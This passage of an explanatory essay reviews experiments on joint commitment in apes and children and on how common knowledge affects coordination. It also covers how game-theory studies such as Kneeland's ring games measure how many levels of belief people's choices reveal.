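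The solitary activities control for habit. If bonobos tended to finish whatever they had started, they should have returned to social and solitary activities equally often. But this comparison does not rule out that being groomed is more enjoyable than grooming oneself. Heesen, Genty and colleagues also found that the effort bonobos put into signalling when they stopped and resumed varied with the partners' relationship and their roles in the activity, which is harder to explain by enjoyment alone.

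*Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* (2021) studied 1,242 natural bouts of play and grooming among captive bonobos and chimpanzees. The animals often looked at each other and exchanged signals before they began, and they did so before parting in 92% of the bonobos' interactions and 86% of the chimpanzees'. Among bonobos in particular, close friends spent less time on these exchanges, much as people are less formal with friends.

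An ape that looks at its partner before leaving may be taking leave, but it may also be checking that the partner won't follow or attack. Neither study shows that an ape left behind thinks its partner did something wrong. This part of Gilbert's account would be the hardest to detect in an animal without language. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, human cooperation differs from that of other species partly because people regulate it by norms.

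### Frustration, habit and a raised eyebrow

Children's protests are similarly hard to interpret. A child who loses a prize because a partner lets her down will be upset whether or not she thinks they had an agreement. She may also complain out of habit, because adults have taught her to correct mistakes. To rule out the lost prize as the explanation, an experimenter has to keep the loss the same and vary only the commitment or the reason for the partner's failure.

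Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2017) studied how three-year-olds react when a partner fails to do her part in a joint game. The 144 children agreed in pairs to play, but the game then broke down because one child deliberately abandoned it, because that child did not know how to play, or because the apparatus broke. The other child protested that the partner had done wrong mainly when the partner had abandoned the game. Children tended to teach a partner who did not know how to play and to blame the apparatus when it broke. Since the game ended early in every case, frustration alone should have produced much the same reaction each time.

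In *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children*, Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter varied the commitment between partners using only a look. Seventy-two five-year-olds played a stag hunt with marbles, in which talking was against the rules. A child could roll a marble towards a small prize, which was certain, or a big one, which the child would win only if the partner chose it too. The partner was a puppet, and the child couldn't be sure that it had seen the big prize. Just before the choice, the experimenter holding the puppet either looked at the child with wide eyes and raised eyebrows or met the child's eyes with a neutral expression.

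After the expressive look, 78% of the children went for the big prize, compared with 47% after the neutral one. The puppet always chose the small prize, so all of these children got nothing. Of these, the children who had received the expressive look frowned, slumped or fidgeted more, averaging 3.75 such signs compared with 1.65. But only one child in each group said the puppet had done something wrong. Siposova and colleagues suggest that the children may have taken the look to mean "I can see it!" and not as a promise. They may also have blamed themselves for misreading an adult.

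A second experiment removed the doubt about what the partner could see. The 72 children, aged six or seven, played with an adult whose eyes they saw through a tube. The adult gave one of the two looks, then did not join the child in going for the big prize. Siposova and colleagues counted a protest only if the child used a word such as "should" or "wrong" and referred to something the adult had communicated. After the expressive look, 47% of children protested, compared with 17% after the neutral one. In the first 30 seconds, before anyone asked the children questions, the figures were 39% and 17%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

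Disappointment alone cannot explain this result, because every child in the comparison had tried for the big prize and lost it, and 75% in each group said afterwards that they had expected the adult to join them. A general habit of correcting adults cannot explain it either, because both groups had the same training, in which the children had to show that they were willing to correct the adult.

A more specific habit is harder to rule out. In some training rounds, the adult said she would cooperate and then didn't, and another experimenter encouraged the children to correct her if they stayed silent. This may have taught them that signalling one thing and doing another is a mistake in this game. The scoring also favoured the expected result, since a child who had received only a neutral look had less communication to complain about. The experiment is good evidence that children treat a look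 as a commitment, but weaker evidence that they would have protested without being taught to.

Of the 16 children who raised their eyebrows or nodded in return, 11 protested, compared with 6 of the 18 who did not respond. The difference fits Gilbert's idea that both partners have to express their readiness, but with so few children it could be due to chance.

### Whether partners need permission to leave

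Gilbert and Bratman both appeal to intuitions about everyday cases, but their intuitions differ. Bratman imagines two people who happen to meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together, chatting, until one leaves a few blocks later. He thinks it would be strained to insist that either needs the other's permission to leave. Gilbert imagines Heinrich, who is out for a walk with Andrea when he says "Oh No!" and hurries away. Gilbert thinks Andrea will understand that he has made a mistake in leaving like that.

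In *Normativity in joint action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar gave American adults short stories and asked for ratings from 0 to 6. In one set, which 153 people read, Will's car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, helps to push for a few seconds, or offers to help and pushes for many minutes. In the last two versions, he then leaves without a word. The median rating of Alexander's obligation to tell Will he was leaving was 0 if he had walked past, 4 if he had helped briefly and 3.5 if he had helped for longer. Ratings of his obligation to help in the first place did not differ significantly between the versions, so people seem to have thought that the duty to say something came from pushing the car together.

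Participants were less sure that Will could complain. Another 152 people rated how acceptable it would be for him to call out "Hey, where are you going?". The median rating was 3 after brief help and 1 when Alexander had walked past, but ratings after longer help did not differ significantly from those after no help. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that a rebuke seems ungrateful when the other person was doing you a favour. They therefore turned to Bratman's walkers, who are on equal terms. People recognised a right to rebuke the walker who left, but the median rating was only 1, compared with 0 for two strangers who happened to walk side by side. The effect on the duty to notify was much larger.

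Neither result tests whether a partner needs permission. For Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, 214 American adults each read one of four versions of the walk and rated how far the two people were acting together and whether the one who left had to seek permission. These were the medians:

| What the walkers did | Acting together | Had to seek permission |
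|---|---|---|
| Walked side by side | 1 | 0 |
| Spotted each other and chatted | 2.5 | 0 |
| Also laughed and kept pace | 4 | 1 |
| Exchanged promises | 4 | 3 |

People thought that walkers who laughed and kept pace were acting together as much as those who exchanged promises, but only the promises led many people to think that a walker needed permission to leave. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that Gilbert is right to connect joint action with obligation but wrong about which obligation it is, because partners have to say that they are leaving but don't have to ask permission.

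The story may not be a fair test of her account, however. It closely resembles her own example of Patty and Fred, who meet by chance and understand that either can stop at any time. Marta and José, who set out for the bank together, would be a harder case for her critics.

*Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action* (Löhr, 2022) raises other objections. People may have been thinking of good manners when they said that a partner should give notice. An obligation that someone can end just by saying so may also be too weak to support a theory like Gilbert's. And the survey asked whether partners "should" give notice but whether they "have to" seek permission, which sounds stricter. *Response to Löhr* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, 2023) answers the first objection by arguing that it matters when the manners apply. If every joint action makes them apply, joint action does create obligations, but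 if only some do, Bratman could be right. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar also asked 101 more people about permission using "should", and stood by their conclusion.

The ratings come from people reading about strangers, so they may not show what those people would do if their own companion walked off. They do suggest that an observer should look at how a walker leaves. A walker who says "I'm off" and goes without waiting for an answer has done what most people expect of a partner, so leaving this way is little evidence against a shared plan. Leaving without a word is stronger evidence against one, unless the walker was simply rude. Signs of affection are less useful evidence than either. In *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024) found that people are more willing to say that two people are acting together if they are friends, but do not think that friendship changes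 what partners owe each other.

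## Do people act differently when something is common knowledge?

An observer cannot see common knowledge, but if people act differently when they have it, their actions can be evidence of it. Experimenters test whether people do act differently by keeping the facts the same and changing only what each person knows about the others' knowledge. In the best-known of these experiments, about 85% of people tried to cooperate after a loudspeaker announcement, compared with about half after a messenger had told both partners the same thing.

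### The butcher and the baker

Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues published four experiments on this question in 2014, with 1,033 participants in total. They presented the stag hunt as a story about a market, pairing people online and making one a butcher and the other a baker, as the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* explains. Each could earn a small but certain profit by working alone (the hare), or both could earn more if the butcher made hot dogs and the baker made buns (the stag).

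The conditions differed in how the players learned that working together would pay well that day. Here they are from the baker's side, with Thomas's round figures for the share of people who tried to work together:

| How the news travels | What the baker knows | Share who tried |
|---|---|---|
| A messenger tells the baker | The news, but not whether the butcher has heard it | about 15% |
| The messenger adds that the butcher has heard it too | That the butcher knows | about 50% |
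| The messenger adds that the butcher knows the baker has heard it | That the butcher knows that the baker knows | about 50% |
| A loudspeaker broadcasts it to the whole market | Common knowledge | about 85% |

The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, an account of a lecture by Pinker, gives slightly different figures: about 10% with private knowledge, just under half with shared knowledge and about 90% with common knowledge. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that the rate for private knowledge stayed near 15% even when the team varied the payoffs or the number of people involved.

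The two middle conditions had similar results, although they call for different decisions. A baker who knows only that the butcher has heard the news has a partner with private knowledge, and about 85% of people with private knowledge work alone. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the baker should try to cooperate only if successful cooperation pays more than 6.7 times as much as working alone. When the messenger adds that the butcher knows the baker has heard, the butcher is in the position the baker was in before. About half the people in that position try to cooperate, so cooperation only has to pay more than twice as much as working alone. Someone who worked this out would be much more willing to cooperate with the extra level of knowledge than without it. Most participants apparently noticed that both partners knew, but took little account of how many levels of knowledge there were.

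Thomas and his colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a category distinct from any finite number of levels. The rates fit this conclusion, but they also fit a simpler one, that people distinguish only between what they alone have heard, what both partners have heard and what someone has announced. The loudspeaker message was also easier to follow than the messenger's, so some people may have worked alone because the messenger's account of who knew what confused them.

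### A chore that only one person needs to do

Common knowledge should have a different effect when a group needs just one volunteer. Thomas, De Freitas and their colleagues tested this in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), which Pinker describes in a book excerpt published by Behavioral Scientist. Participants imagined being merchants who earned a fixed profit each day. On some days the market's owner needed one of them to do a chore that would cost the volunteer half the day's earnings. If nobody volunteered, he fined every merchant the whole day's earnings.

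Suppose it is common knowledge that the owner needs help. A merchant who volunteers keeps half his earnings for certain. One who holds back keeps everything if somebody else volunteers and nothing otherwise, so the two choices are equally good when the chance that somebody else volunteers is exactly one half. If there are two merchants and both behave alike, each therefore volunteers half the time in equilibrium. With *n* merchants, each volunteers with a probability *p* that satisfies

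1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 1/2

For five merchants, *p* is about 0.16. The chance that nobody helps is 25% with two merchants and about 42% with five. This is the *bystander effect*, the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. Psychologists usually explain it by saying that each person feels less responsible, but here it follows from the payoffs.

Private messages change the calculation, because a merchant may know something about the others' knowledge that they do not know he knows:

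| What the merchant knows | What he should expect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The owner needs help | Nobody else may know about it | Volunteer |
| The others know this too, but think he doesn't | They will feel they have to act | Hold back |
| The others know that he knows, but think he is unaware of that | They will leave it to him | Volunteer |
| He also knows that they know he knows that they know, but they are unaware of this | They will expect him to hold back, and act | Hold back |

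Participants roughly followed this pattern, tending to volunteer with private knowledge and at the third level, and to hold back at the second and fourth. After a loudspeaker announcement, the rate of volunteering was in between. When people had common knowledge, they volunteered less in groups of five merchants than in groups of two, but group size made little or no difference at the other levels.

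This is better evidence than the hot-dog experiments that people can use beliefs about beliefs, because each added level reversed what participants did. If each reassuring message had just made them more confident, their choices would not have alternated. An observer can also look at how willingness to help changes with group size, as well as how many people help. If willingness drops as the group grows, its members probably think that everyone else is aware of the problem and is making the same calculation. But the messenger told participants who knew what, and people who have to work this out for themselves may not reach the fourth level.

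### Coordinating without common knowledge

Other experiments show that people often risk trying to coordinate without common knowledge. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) describe a game in which two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. They would both like to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go straight to the office. Going to different places is much worse for them than both going to the office.

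Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them are early enough for coffee, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and be heading for the office for the same reason, so the person who arrives at 8:40 should go there too. As in the electronic mail game, the same argument applies at every further level of knowledge, in this case back to 8:10.

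Bolander and colleagues ran the game with 680 people online and 122 university students. The online players started with a $10 bonus and lost some of it in each round, and the largest penalty for a failed meeting could be 921 times the smallest. Participants still tried to meet in the canteen when they had only the shallowest shared knowledge that there was time, and they kept trying after costly failures. Bolander and colleagues think people find a moderate number of levels of shared knowledge practically indistinguishable from common knowledge. An observer who saw two of these players having coffee at 8:45 would be wrong to conclude that they had common knowledge.

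In *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018) used a game modelled on joining a protest. Each of 165 people played in groups with four other players, not knowing that these were computers. Staying out earned 50 units. Joining earned 150 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise, so joining earned more on average if the chance that enough others would join was above one in three. Some people needed one other player to join, and some needed three.

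In one arrangement, all five players were connected and could see how many others each of them needed. In one condition, participants also saw a diagram of the whole network, which showed that everyone else could see this too. In another, they saw only their own connections. Korkmaz and colleagues were testing a theory that predicts players who needed three others would always join if they saw the whole network, and never if they saw only their own connections. When players could not send messages, 61–79% joined with the diagram and 59–79% without it, depending on what the other players needed. The difference was not statistically significant.

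This directly challenges the loudspeaker result, since only the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge changed. The results may differ because anybody can tell that others have heard a loudspeaker, whereas people have to study a network diagram to work out who can see what.

Messages had a much larger effect. Some participants needed only one other person to join, but their four neighbours all needed three. Of these participants, 86% joined when they saw only their own connections and nobody could send messages. When players could announce their intentions, the computer players truthfully said they would stay out, and only 18% of these participants joined. Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the drop to common knowledge that the others would not take part. But a player whose neighbours have all said they will stay out has a good reason to do the same, without considering what the players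 know about one another's knowledge.

Common knowledge may sometimes reduce coordination. In *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013), pairs of players repeated a game in which both do best if both choose the highest option, but a player who chooses high does badly if the partner chooses low. After a few rounds, the players received advice to choose the option that would be best for both. Korkmaz and colleagues report that under some conditions, players coordinated more often when they had only two levels of knowledge about the advice than when it was common knowledge.

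*Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment* (Külpmann and Khantadze, 2016), another laboratory study, found that about 76% of people made the choice that would be best for everyone, despite having no common knowledge. It traced the failures of 9% of players to beliefs about what others would do, and those of another 9% to beliefs about others' beliefs. Because the rate was already so high, common knowledge could not have raised it much.

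### The objection from coral

Even when an announcement changes behaviour, people may not be thinking about each other's thoughts. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea together, using the full moon as a shared cue, without believing anything about what other corals have noticed. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, acknowledge that the earlier experiments do not rule out a similar explanation for people. A loudspeaker might directly trigger an urge to cooperate, as moonlight triggers spawning.

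People may learn to act on public announcements after often seeing others do so. The dissertation *Mindreading for Cooperation* points out that people often coordinate by repeating choices that worked before. On this explanation, a baker who hears the loudspeaker makes buns because joining in after an announcement has usually gone well.

The bystander experiment is evidence against a trigger that always makes people join in, since people volunteered less after the loudspeaker than after a private message. But they may have a more specific habit, having learned that when everyone has heard about a chore, someone else usually does it, especially in a large group. That habit would explain the loudspeaker results, but not the zigzag after the messenger's announcements.

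An experiment on embarrassment comes closer to separating the event from beliefs about it. The Association for Psychological Science describes how Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker asked people to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to a panel of judges they saw on a video feed. Some singers believed the judges did not know the singers could see them. Others believed the feed worked both ways and that the judges knew this. Both groups actually saw a recording.

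The singers were embarrassed in both conditions, but much more so when they thought the judges knew about the two-way feed. The judges were equally visible in both, so the difference must have come from what the singers believed the judges knew. This still takes only a few levels of belief, since thinking "they know I can see them watching me" was enough to embarrass the singers. Embarrassment is also not coordination, so people may think about other minds when they sing to judges but act on a simple cue in a market.

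Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, studied how an announcement leads to cooperation, using a game in which a group earns a shared benefit only if enough members contribute. Common knowledge of how much the group needed led adults to contribute more, apparently by making them more certain that others would contribute. In a separate study, children could use common knowledge to solve a coordination problem by age six, again apparently because it made them more certain of their partners.

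If this is right, people do more than coral does, because they form expectations about what others will do. But they need not believe anything about what others expect. The same result would be likely if people had learned that announcements make others cooperate, which is roughly how Lederman thinks his game-show contestants manage without common knowledge.

The economist Steven Bosworth designed a stag hunt to test whether beliefs about others' beliefs matter in their own right. Players were especially willing to take the risky option when they believed that others expected them to take it. But players who learned that others thought them unlikely to take it acted no differently from players who didn't know what others thought. A pure reflex would not explain the first result, but if players had been reasoning consistently about what their partners would do, they should also have responded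 to learning that others had low expectations of them.

### What onlookers infer from a public event

De Freitas and colleagues instead asked whether people who see or read about a public event conclude that those present have deeply nested beliefs about it. Earlier work by James Lee and Pinker suggested that they might. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants in that study read about Michael, who is driving Lisa home after dinner and either hints that she might come up to his apartment or asks her outright to have sex. After the hint, participants became less certain with each added layer of what Michael and Lisa believed about each other's beliefs, but after the direct question they remained certain at every layer.

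In their first study, De Freitas and colleagues analysed the answers of 60 people, each of whom read three short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of the garden that the two neighbours share. There were three versions:

- **Public:** Edward and Sally are talking in the garden and both see the crash.
- **Asymmetric:** Only Edward is in the garden. Sally's roommate phones her to describe the crash and mentions that Edward saw it. Edward doesn't know about the call.
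- **Reciprocal:** The roommate then goes outside and tells Edward about the call. Each now knows that the other knows, but Sally has no way of knowing that Edward has found out.

Participants moved a slider to rate how certain they were that Edward was thinking various things. The simplest was that a crash had just happened. The thought "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash" had two embeddings, and others had four or six. Those with six were split into two sentences with varied verbs to make them easier to follow.

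For public events, participants' average certainty was 87.7% for the event itself, 76.2% for two embeddings, 74.1% for four and 72.5% for six. An ideal observer would be certain in every case. Participants lost some confidence when they had to consider beliefs about beliefs, but further levels made little difference. When the event was not public, they were much less certain of beliefs that the story did not justify, though still more certain than they should have been.

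The researchers could not test an infinite series, so they wrote a thought with 18 embeddings, far too long for anyone to follow. They described three commentators who all found this thought difficult to think about. One still believed that Edward and Sally knew about each other's knowledge however far the series went, another believed they did not, and the third believed there was no way to tell. Participants chose the commentator they agreed with.

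The second study used cartoon videos instead of stories, in case people could understand nested knowledge but not the sentences describing it. De Freitas and colleagues analysed the answers of 57 people. Edward and Sally were now security guards in a library where a student spilled coffee. They either saw the spill in full view of each other, saw it from separate aisles without seeing each other, or spied on each other through gaps between the shelves. In a further version, each later discovered from security footage that the other had spied on them.

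With the spill in full view, participants were almost as certain of the nested beliefs as that the guards knew about the spill. When the guards had only private knowledge, certainty about nested beliefs averaged between 30.2% and 35.5%, although nothing in the video justified any of them. The table gives the share of participants in each study who agreed that the 18-level belief was justified:

| Study | What the characters had | Agreed that the belief was justified |
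|---|---|---|
| Stories | Asymmetric information | 23.3% |
| Stories | Public information | 63.3% |
| Videos | Private information | 17.5% |
| Videos | Public information | 89.5% |

Most people can tell a public event from a private one and draw the appropriate conclusion, but a sizeable minority also see common knowledge where there is none. De Freitas and colleagues compare this error to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what you know. Two of them made this error themselves while planning the studies, crediting a character with a level of belief that the information didn't justify, until the third noticed.

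These errors matter more when public events are rare. Suppose an observer is as accurate as the average participant in the video study and has to classify events as private or public. When she concludes that something is common knowledge, she will be right about 84% of the time if half of the events are public, but only about 36% of the time if one in ten is. Real observers may do worse, because the participants had seen exactly who was looking at whom.

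The long probe may also measure a sense that the spill was out in the open, which is simpler than a belief in endless levels. A participant with that sense would naturally side with the commentator who thought both guards knew about the spill "and so on". De Freitas and colleagues think that people represent common knowledge through this sense of openness and can derive particular nested beliefs from it when they need to. Asking about nested beliefs also has limits, since people easily lose track of them.

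Above all, the participants judged characters and did not have to act. Their answers show that onlookers can infer deep beliefs from a public event when asked. Edward himself might not consider Sally's thoughts as he goes to fetch a mop. The studies make it more plausible that people draw such inferences before they coordinate, but they don't show that people do.

### Publicity outside the laboratory

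Field experiments can vary publicity in places where people know each other and have something at stake. Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, studied a radio programme about violence against women. The programme could influence listeners by persuading them individually or by informing them that their neighbours had heard it too. Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms* describes the setting, San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in Oaxaca, Mexico. In 2013 Arias worked with a local organisation to produce an hour-long audio soap opera for the community.

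Some people received the programme on a CD, and others were invited to a meeting where they could hear it together. The invitation was meant to match the attention people got from being handed a CD. Arias also compared private listening with a public broadcast. In a survey of 340 people, he found that the programme reduced acceptance of violence against women through a social effect, and found no sign that it did so by persuading people individually. Listeners also thought that others in the community were less accepting of violence. These changes did not always require a meeting, so a broadcast that everyone knew others could hear may have been enough.

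This is more realistic than the market story, and the content was the same for everyone. But it comes from one close-knit community, and the survey recorded attitudes, which people may report differently when they think their neighbours' views have changed. A public broadcast can also start conversations, so a listener may change her mind because of a cousin's arguments and not because she knows that the whole village heard the programme.

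In an experiment in India, telling a village who had been given information sometimes made people less willing to talk. In November 2016 the government suddenly withdrew India's two largest banknotes, and people were confused about the rules for exchanging them. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2018), in *When Less Is More*, gave villagers information about the rules. They informed everyone in some villages and only a few people in others, and they varied whether the village learned who had been informed.

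When only a few villagers had the information, publicly identifying them led to more conversations, better knowledge of the rules and better decisions. When everyone had it, making this public had the opposite effect on all three. The researchers explain that villagers needed to ask questions to understand the rules, but worried about what their questions would reveal. If the whole village knows you received the information, asking about it suggests you couldn't understand it.

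People may have asked fewer questions because they cared about what others would infer from a question, although a general habit of not asking about things everyone has been told would look much the same. A simple urge to join in after a public announcement would not explain the drop. The experiment shows that common knowledge can make a group quieter and less well informed, so an observer who looks for it only where people act together more will miss some cases.

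### Working backwards from behaviour

Suppose an observer knows that a baker has heard the good news about hot dogs but not how he heard it. She considers private knowledge, shared knowledge and common knowledge equally likely, and then sees whether he tries to work with the butcher. Using Thomas's rates of 15%, 50% and 85%, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| What the baker had | If he tries to cooperate | If he works alone |
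|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | 10% | 57% |
| Shared knowledge | 33% | 33% |
| Common knowledge | 57% | 10% |

One choice therefore changes the probabilities but doesn't establish whether there is common knowledge. If the observer had initially thought that one in ten such messages was public, and that the other two kinds were equally common, the probability of common knowledge after seeing him cooperate would be only 23%.

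She can learn much more from a crowd. Suppose twenty bakers all heard the news in the same way and choose independently, and seventeen try to cooperate. This result is more than 200 times as likely at the rate for common knowledge as at the rate for shared knowledge. If fourteen try, the result is about equally likely at either rate.

But this calculation assumes that only half of people cooperate without common knowledge. In Külpmann and Khantadze's experiment, about 76% did. If that were the rate in the market, seventeen cooperators out of twenty would be only 1.6 times as likely with common knowledge as without it. In the network game, where participation was about the same whether or not players saw the whole network, even a very large crowd would be almost no evidence of common knowledge. She needs to know how often people cooperate without common knowledge in the situation she is watching,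 and she cannot use the rate from a different game.

A change in behaviour is easier to interpret. If the bakers had already heard the news privately but began making buns only when the loudspeaker repeated it, the observer could conclude that they changed because the news was now public. She would still not know whether they had thought about the butchers' beliefs or had just learned to act on announcements, because the experimenters' rates show how often people made each choice when news spread in different ways, but not what they were thinking.

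Who succeeds may provide further evidence. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) models how behaviour spreads when people need common knowledge to act, and compares this with practices that people copy from each other and with cruder rules of thumb. In the model, a person's success at tasks requiring common knowledge depends mainly on how many of their contacts know each other and how often they form a link between other people. Success depends on different factors when people copy each other, and is much more equal.

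An observer with a map of a real network could therefore test whether people were waiting for common knowledge or following their friends, even if the same number took part in either case. The test assumes that the map is complete and that people use one of the modelled rules. People with many interconnected friends may also join in because those friends pressure them, which could produce a similar pattern without common knowledge.

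## How many levels of belief can choices reveal?

Economists have tried to measure, from choices alone, how far people think about each other's thoughts. They have used games in which each further layer of reasoning should lead to a different choice.

The best-known game for studying this question is the guessing game. In one form, many people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the closer a player comes to two-thirds of the average, the more she earns. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50, so she guesses 33. If she thinks everyone else will reason that way, she guesses 22, and one more step takes her to 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the game's only equilibrium.

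The economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the first experiment on such games in 1995 and introduced the level-k model to describe the results. In that model, 33 is the guess of a level-1 player, 22 of a level-2 player and 15 of a level-3 player. But several other people would also guess 22:

- someone who sees that the steps lead to 0, but thinks the others will stop at 33
- someone who takes only one step, but thinks that people who choose without thinking average 33 and not 50
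- someone who remembers an average of 33 from an earlier game and expects the same again
- someone who was born on the 22nd

Economists also count layers by the *order of rationality*. A player of order 1 is rational, so she makes the best choice given what she expects of others. A player of order 2 also believes that the others are rational, and a player of order 3 also believes that they believe this of each other. In the guessing game, no rational player goes above 67, because the average cannot exceed 100. If she believes that the others are rational, she won't go above 44, and orders 3 and 4 lower the limit to 30 and 20. A guess of 22 is therefore compatible with order 3 but not order 4.

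| Guess | Level in the level-k model | Highest order of rationality compatible with the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 2 |
| 22 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | 3 | 4 |

The counts differ because the level-k model specifies what unthinking players do, while the order of rationality allows any belief that fits the stated layers.

### A ring of four players

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) used a game in which the experimenter can change one player's payoffs without changing anyone else's. Four players form a ring. Ann's earnings depend on her own choice and Bob's, Bob's on his own and Carol's, Carol's on her own and Dan's, and Dan's on his own and Ann's. Everyone can see all the payoffs.

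Two payoff tables from *Identifying high-order rationality*, a blog post about Kneeland's paper, are enough to build an example. This one is Dan's:

| Dan's choice | Ann chooses A | Ann chooses B | Ann chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| **B** | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| **C** | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Dan should choose A whatever Ann does. Ann, Bob and Carol all have the other table:

| Own choice | Next player chooses A | Next player chooses B | Next player chooses C |
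|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **B** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **C** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

None of these three has a choice that is always best. The best reply to A is A, the best reply to B is C, and the best reply to C is B.

Now suppose they play a second game, in which the experimenter swaps the top and bottom rows of Dan's table, so that C is always best for him. Nobody else's payoffs change, but everyone's best choice does, provided that they reason far enough around the ring:

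| Player | First game | Second game | Order of rationality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | A | C | 1 |
| Carol | A | B | 2 |
| Bob | A | C | 3 |
| Ann | A | B | 4 |

Carol only has to expect Dan to choose sensibly. Bob has to expect Carol to expect this, and Ann has to expect Bob to work out what Carol will do.

In Kneeland's experiment, each person played all four roles in both games. To interpret their choices, she assumed that people do not respond to payoffs further around the ring than they reason, which economists call an exclusion restriction. A rational person who doesn't consider whether others are rational will switch letters between the games as Dan but not as Carol. Carol's table is the same in both games, and this person has no reason to expect Dan to choose differently. Someone with an order of 2 also switches as Carol, but not as Bob or Ann, and each higher order adds the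 next role up the ring. One lucky choice would not give a person a high order, because they also have to choose correctly in the easier roles.

This assumption plays much the same role as the level-0 player in the level-k model. Kneeland only has to assume that people's expectations stay the same when payoffs beyond the reach of their reasoning change, and doesn't have to know what they expect of an unthinking player.

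The 116 participants took at least 90 seconds on each game and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. Kneeland found that 93% were rational, 71% also believed others were rational, and 44% also believed that others held that belief about others. 22% had an order of at least 4. The percentages are cumulative.

Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) lists every participant's choices. Of these participants, 79 matched one of the four predicted patterns exactly. Kneeland assigned another 30 to a pattern by allowing for error, and nine of those 30 made the same eight choices. They switched correctly in Ann's role, which requires an order of 4, but not in Bob's, which requires only 3. Random slips are unlikely to produce so many identical records, so these nine people may have had a reason for switching that the classification does not account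 for.

*Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2019) cites more direct evidence against the exclusion restriction, from an experiment by Lim and Xiong. People played Kneeland's ring games several times, and up to 77% of them chose differently at least once. If people often change their choices when the payoffs stay the same, an experimenter cannot be sure that someone who switches is responding to Dan's new payoffs.

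### Limited ability or doubts about others

A person with an order of 2 may be unable to reason further, or may think it pointless because the others won't. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, give the example of two attorneys who have faced each other in many cases. Ann may have learned from experience not to count on Bob being rational, however well she can reason. The difference matters for predicting her behaviour. If Ann has reached the limit of her ability, a cleverer opponent won't make her reason further, but if she just doubts Bob, she might reason further against somebody else.

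Friedenberg and Kneeland separate the two possibilities by distinguishing rational players from *strategic* ones. A strategic player has some method of choosing, possibly a poor one, such as picking any option that could pay her lucky number. Someone can therefore doubt that Dan is rational and still expect his choice to depend on his payoffs.

The ring example shows how such a doubt could appear in Carol's choices. Suppose she thinks Dan has an 80% chance of choosing his best row and a 20% chance of choosing his second-best. In the first game, A is still her best choice. In the second, B would earn her 14.8 on average and C would earn her 16, so she chooses C. If she were certain that Dan was rational, she would have chosen A and then B. If she thought his choice had nothing to do with his payoffs, she would have chosen the same letter twice. Choosing A and then C shows that she has thought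 about Dan's payoffs but doesn't fully trust him to choose rationally.

Friedenberg and Kneeland had 295 undergraduates play ring games with four options per player. To avoid exaggerating any gap between rationality and strategic thinking, they looked for the highest order of rationality and the lowest depth of strategic thinking that fitted each person's choices. Of the 267 people they could classify, 159 (60%) had a depth of strategic thinking greater than their order of rationality. About half of the 267 had an order of rationality of only 1, but half showed strategic thinking four layers deep, the most the game could detect.

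Careless clicking might also produce choices like Carol's. To test this, Friedenberg and Kneeland gave some participants a second version of the games, with only the inferior options of the player in Dan's position rearranged. His best choice and everyone else's payoffs stayed the same. Careless players should have made similar mistakes in both versions, but the two groups' choices differed by more than chance could explain. The choices of 88% of participants fitted a model in which people expect others to be guided partly by rules of thumb, such as choosing the row with the highest total.

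The doubts may also have been sensible. Among people who thought four layers deep, those with a gap could expect to earn £14.61 on average, compared with £13.31 for those without one. The second group chose as if everyone else were reliably rational, but many of the other players weren't.

*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin, 2018) seems to contradict this, concluding that more than half of the level-2 and level-3 players were limited by their own reasoning ability. Participants played some ring games in which everyone chose at the same time and some in which players chose in turn. In the games played in turn, making the choice expected at one's level took an extra step of reasoning. Players already at the limit of their ability could not take this step, but those who had stopped early only because they doubted the other players' reasoning could. A separate test of cognitive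 ability supported the division between these two groups.

The two findings are compatible because they use different standards of ability. Friedenberg and Kneeland give people credit for any response to another player's payoffs, even one based on a rule of thumb, while Jin's test required them to work out another best reply. Carol might correctly guess that Dan likes rows with high totals and still be unable to work out what he would do if he were thinking about Ann. She would then have unused ability by Friedenberg and Kneeland's standard but be at her limit by Jin's. The percentages also cover different groups. Jin's figure concerns only level-2 and level-3 players, while Friedenberg and Kneeland's includes the many participants with an order of 1.

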